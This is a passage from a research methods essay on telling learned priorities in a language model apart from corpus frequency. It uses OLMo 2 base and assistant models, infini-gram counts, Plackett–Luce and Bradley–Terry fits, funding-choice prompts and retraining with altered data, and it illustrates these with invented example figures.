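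For each problem, the researcher needs a global count, corrected for surface forms and other meanings, and a prompt-conditioned count from AND queries. The researcher should finalize both sets of counts before seeing any lists, since it would be easy to search harder for synonyms of a problem that already looks too salient.

The prompts should include at least ten paraphrases with different openings and lengths. To compare the base models with the assistant, the researcher can have all three continue the start of a document, such as a heading followed by the number 1. The assistant should also answer ordinary requests, because those are what its users write.

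Many researchers sample too few outputs to measure a distribution. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models and found that they often look at five to ten outputs to get a feel for a prompt. If antibiotic resistance opens 5% of lists, there is a 60% chance that none of ten sampled lists will open with it. With 1,000 lists, researchers could estimate the 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points. Sampling that many for each prompt at a temperature of 1 is affordable, because a list of ten problems takes about a hundred tokens.

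Reif and colleagues built a tool, GROVE, that draws many outputs as paths through one graph and merges the parts they share. A memorised list would appear as a single path that many outputs follow. In their tests, the graph helped people judge which of two sets of outputs was more varied, but reading the outputs was better for finding detailed differences. Researchers should therefore also read a sample of the lists, especially to find problems that are missing from the fixed set.

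The researcher can then fit the Plackett–Luce model with this score for problem i and prompt p:

b₁ log Gᵢ + b₂ log Cᵢₚ + uᵢ + wᵢₚ

G is the global count, C is the prompt-conditioned count, and w is the extra effect of one prompt's wording. Setting b₂ to zero gives the residuals from the global baseline, and setting b₁ to zero gives the residuals from the prompt-conditioned baseline. The model also needs a constraint, such as a prior that centres u and w on zero.

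Including w matters for the intervals. If the wording typically shifts a problem's score by 0.6, ten prompts leave an uncertainty in u of at least ±0.37, even with unlimited lists. Adding prompts would therefore help more than adding lists. The results might look like this, with invented figures and 95% intervals:

| Problem | u, global baseline | u, prompt-conditioned baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | +0.9 (0.4 to 1.4) | +0.1 (−0.4 to 0.6) |
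| Antibiotic resistance | +1.2 (0.7 to 1.7) | +0.8 (0.3 to 1.3) |
| War | −1.2 (−1.7 to −0.7) | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.3) |

Climate change is recalled more often than its global count predicts, but not more often than its prompt-conditioned count, taken from text about world problems, predicts. Antibiotic resistance exceeds both predictions, with about 2.2 times the odds that its prompt-conditioned count predicts. It is the only one of the three worth testing further as a possible learned priority. But even if none of the 60 problems had a real residual, about three such intervals would exclude zero by chance, so the researcher should choose candidates using half of the prompts and confirm them with the other half.

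### Choices and trade-offs

A learned priority has to show in behaviour other than listing, so agreement with the model's choices is the most direct test. The researcher can describe two projects, each addressing one problem, and ask the model which to fund. In the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Plackett–Luce model for two items, the probability of choosing problem i over problem j is

1 / (1 + exp(−(vᵢ − vⱼ))),

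where v measures how strongly the model favours each problem. Sixty problems form 1,770 pairs. Asking about each pair in both orders, in case the model tends to pick whichever comes first, takes 3,540 prompts. If u reflects learned priorities, problems with a high u should also tend to have a high v.

The choices can mislead in the same way as the polling question. A model might fund malaria nets over climate research because nets are cheap and effective, even if it rates climate change as the more serious problem. The prompts should therefore state each project's cost and results. The researcher can also vary the results to find where the model switches. If it chooses to protect 100 people from resistant infections until the other project protects 220 from floods, its choices give protecting one person from infection about 2.2 times the weight of protecting one from floods.

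The prompts should also describe the problems instead of naming them, for example as "bacteria that drugs no longer kill", though the model may still recognise them. The researcher should check whether v rises with the corpus counts. Even without these complications, 60 problems would give only a rough answer, since a correlation of 0.3 between u and v would have a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.51.

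Asking the model to rate each problem's importance would be easier but less convincing. In *New Measures of Issue Salience*, Niemi and Bartels tested new survey questions that asked American voters in 1979 and 1980 how important different issues were to them. Across several question formats, samples and coding schemes, the answers added little or nothing to explanations of how people voted, although in theory voters should give more weight to the issues they call important. In the study of short summaries, models' importance ratings also did not reflect what the models kept. Stated importance may therefore fail to predict behaviour in both models and people.

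### Different wordings

A residual that appears with only one prompt probably reflects a habit of phrasing. If a model has learned to prioritize antibiotic resistance, u for antibiotic resistance should be higher whether the prompt asks for the most "important", "serious" or "urgent" problems.

It also helps to ask for something other than importance, such as the problems most common in the news. If antibiotic resistance has a u of 0.8 for "important" and 0.1 for "common in the news", the model is probably responding to something connected with importance. If u is 0.8 for both, the topic may just come up easily whenever the model lists problems.

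"Neglected" is a demanding comparison because neglected problems should be mentioned less than their seriousness warrants. If a model responds to the word's meaning, its slope on global frequency should be lower for this prompt, perhaps negative. But the corpus contains lists of neglected problems, and health agencies use "neglected tropical diseases" as a fixed phrase, so a model that names those diseases may be completing the phrase. The prompt-conditioned baseline should remove much of that effect, and what remains can be compared with u for "important".

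### Base models, assistants and post-training text

Comparing the three stages of OLMo 2 can show when a residual appeared. Suppose the finished base model has a slope of 0.5 and a u of 0.2 for antibiotic resistance, while the assistant has a slope of 1.0 and a u of 0.8. If post-training had only sharpened the probabilities, u would have doubled along with the slope, to 0.4. The other 0.4 must come from something else in post-training, unless the baseline fits one model worse than the other. A residual already present in the base model could still reflect a learned priority, so this comparison helps locate a priority but cannot rule one out.

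An extra residual in the assistant may come from text used after the main pretraining stage. A problem's mentions in that later text, which has 35.2 billion tokens, equal its count in infini-gram's index of all the assistant's training text minus its count in OLMo Mix 1124, the main mix. If antibiotic resistance had 500,000 mentions in the main mix and 507,000 in the full index, the later text would contain 7,000, or 0.20 per million tokens, compared with 0.11 in the main mix.

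The subtraction does not isolate post-training, because about 95% of the later text comes from mid-training, according to OLMoTrace's totals. It also works only for exact counts. An approximate AND query with an error of 2% could be wrong by 10,000 mentions, which is more than the whole difference. The full index for the 13B assistant is about 121 million tokens larger than the one for the 32B assistant, so comparing the two can reveal some differences in their later training text, but not the stage at which those differences arose.

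Searching the post-training data directly would be better. They contain only 1.6 billion tokens, so even a full infini-gram index would take about 11 gigabytes. The researcher could then count what matters for lists, such as how often example answers to questions about world problems name antibiotic resistance first. In preference data, the researcher would compare the answers that raters preferred with those they rejected. If a problem appears in 300 preferred answers and 100 rejected ones, training may have made the model more likely to name it, even though 400 mentions would hardly change a corpus count.

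If adding these counts to the recall model brings u close to zero, post-training text is enough to explain the residual. The mediator objection applies here too, since the model could have learned a priority from those same examples. If u stays high, the cause could be a pattern the counts missed, such as answers that stress drug safety without naming antibiotic resistance.

### Changing the training data

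The strongest evidence about causes comes from deliberately changing the training data. Survey research also had difficulty establishing causes. The paper on television news argued that comparing issues at a single moment can mislead because problems come and go, so it used experiments. When researchers choose what coverage people see, the viewers' own priorities can't have shaped that coverage.

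Some experiments with language models have changed the data in this way, but for other purposes. Kim and colleagues studied test scores, Skobelev and colleagues studied the variety of answers, and Arabi and colleagues studied the simulation of an unfair coin. None of them tested whether the models also came to treat anything as more important.

To find out, a researcher could continue training a small open model on text about invented problems, varying frequency and gravity in the same experiment, and compare the model's lists with how it divides a budget. Each combination of frequency and gravity should have several problems, with names assigned at random so that no name has a lasting advantage. The figures in this invented example are log odds relative to the problems that the text mentions rarely and describes as mild:

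| Training text | Listing | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, mild | 0 | 0 |
| Frequent, mild | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Rare, grave | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Frequent, grave | 2.1 | 0.9 |

Here, frequency adds 1.5 to listing but only 0.1 to the budget, so repetition has mostly taught the model to write certain names. Grave descriptions add 0.6 to listing and 0.8 to the budget, as we would expect of a learned priority.

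For a real problem, the researcher could remove examples instead. Suppose the post-training data contain 2,000 answers that name antibiotic resistance early in a list. Repeating post-training from the same base model without those answers would show whether they caused its residual u. A second model, trained without 2,000 randomly chosen answers, would show how much u changes just because there are less data. Repeating post-training takes far less compute than repeating pretraining, which uses about 2,900 times as much text. If u falls only in the first model and that model's funding choices stay the same, the removed answers affected only what it lists. If its funding choices change too, the answers also affected its priorities.
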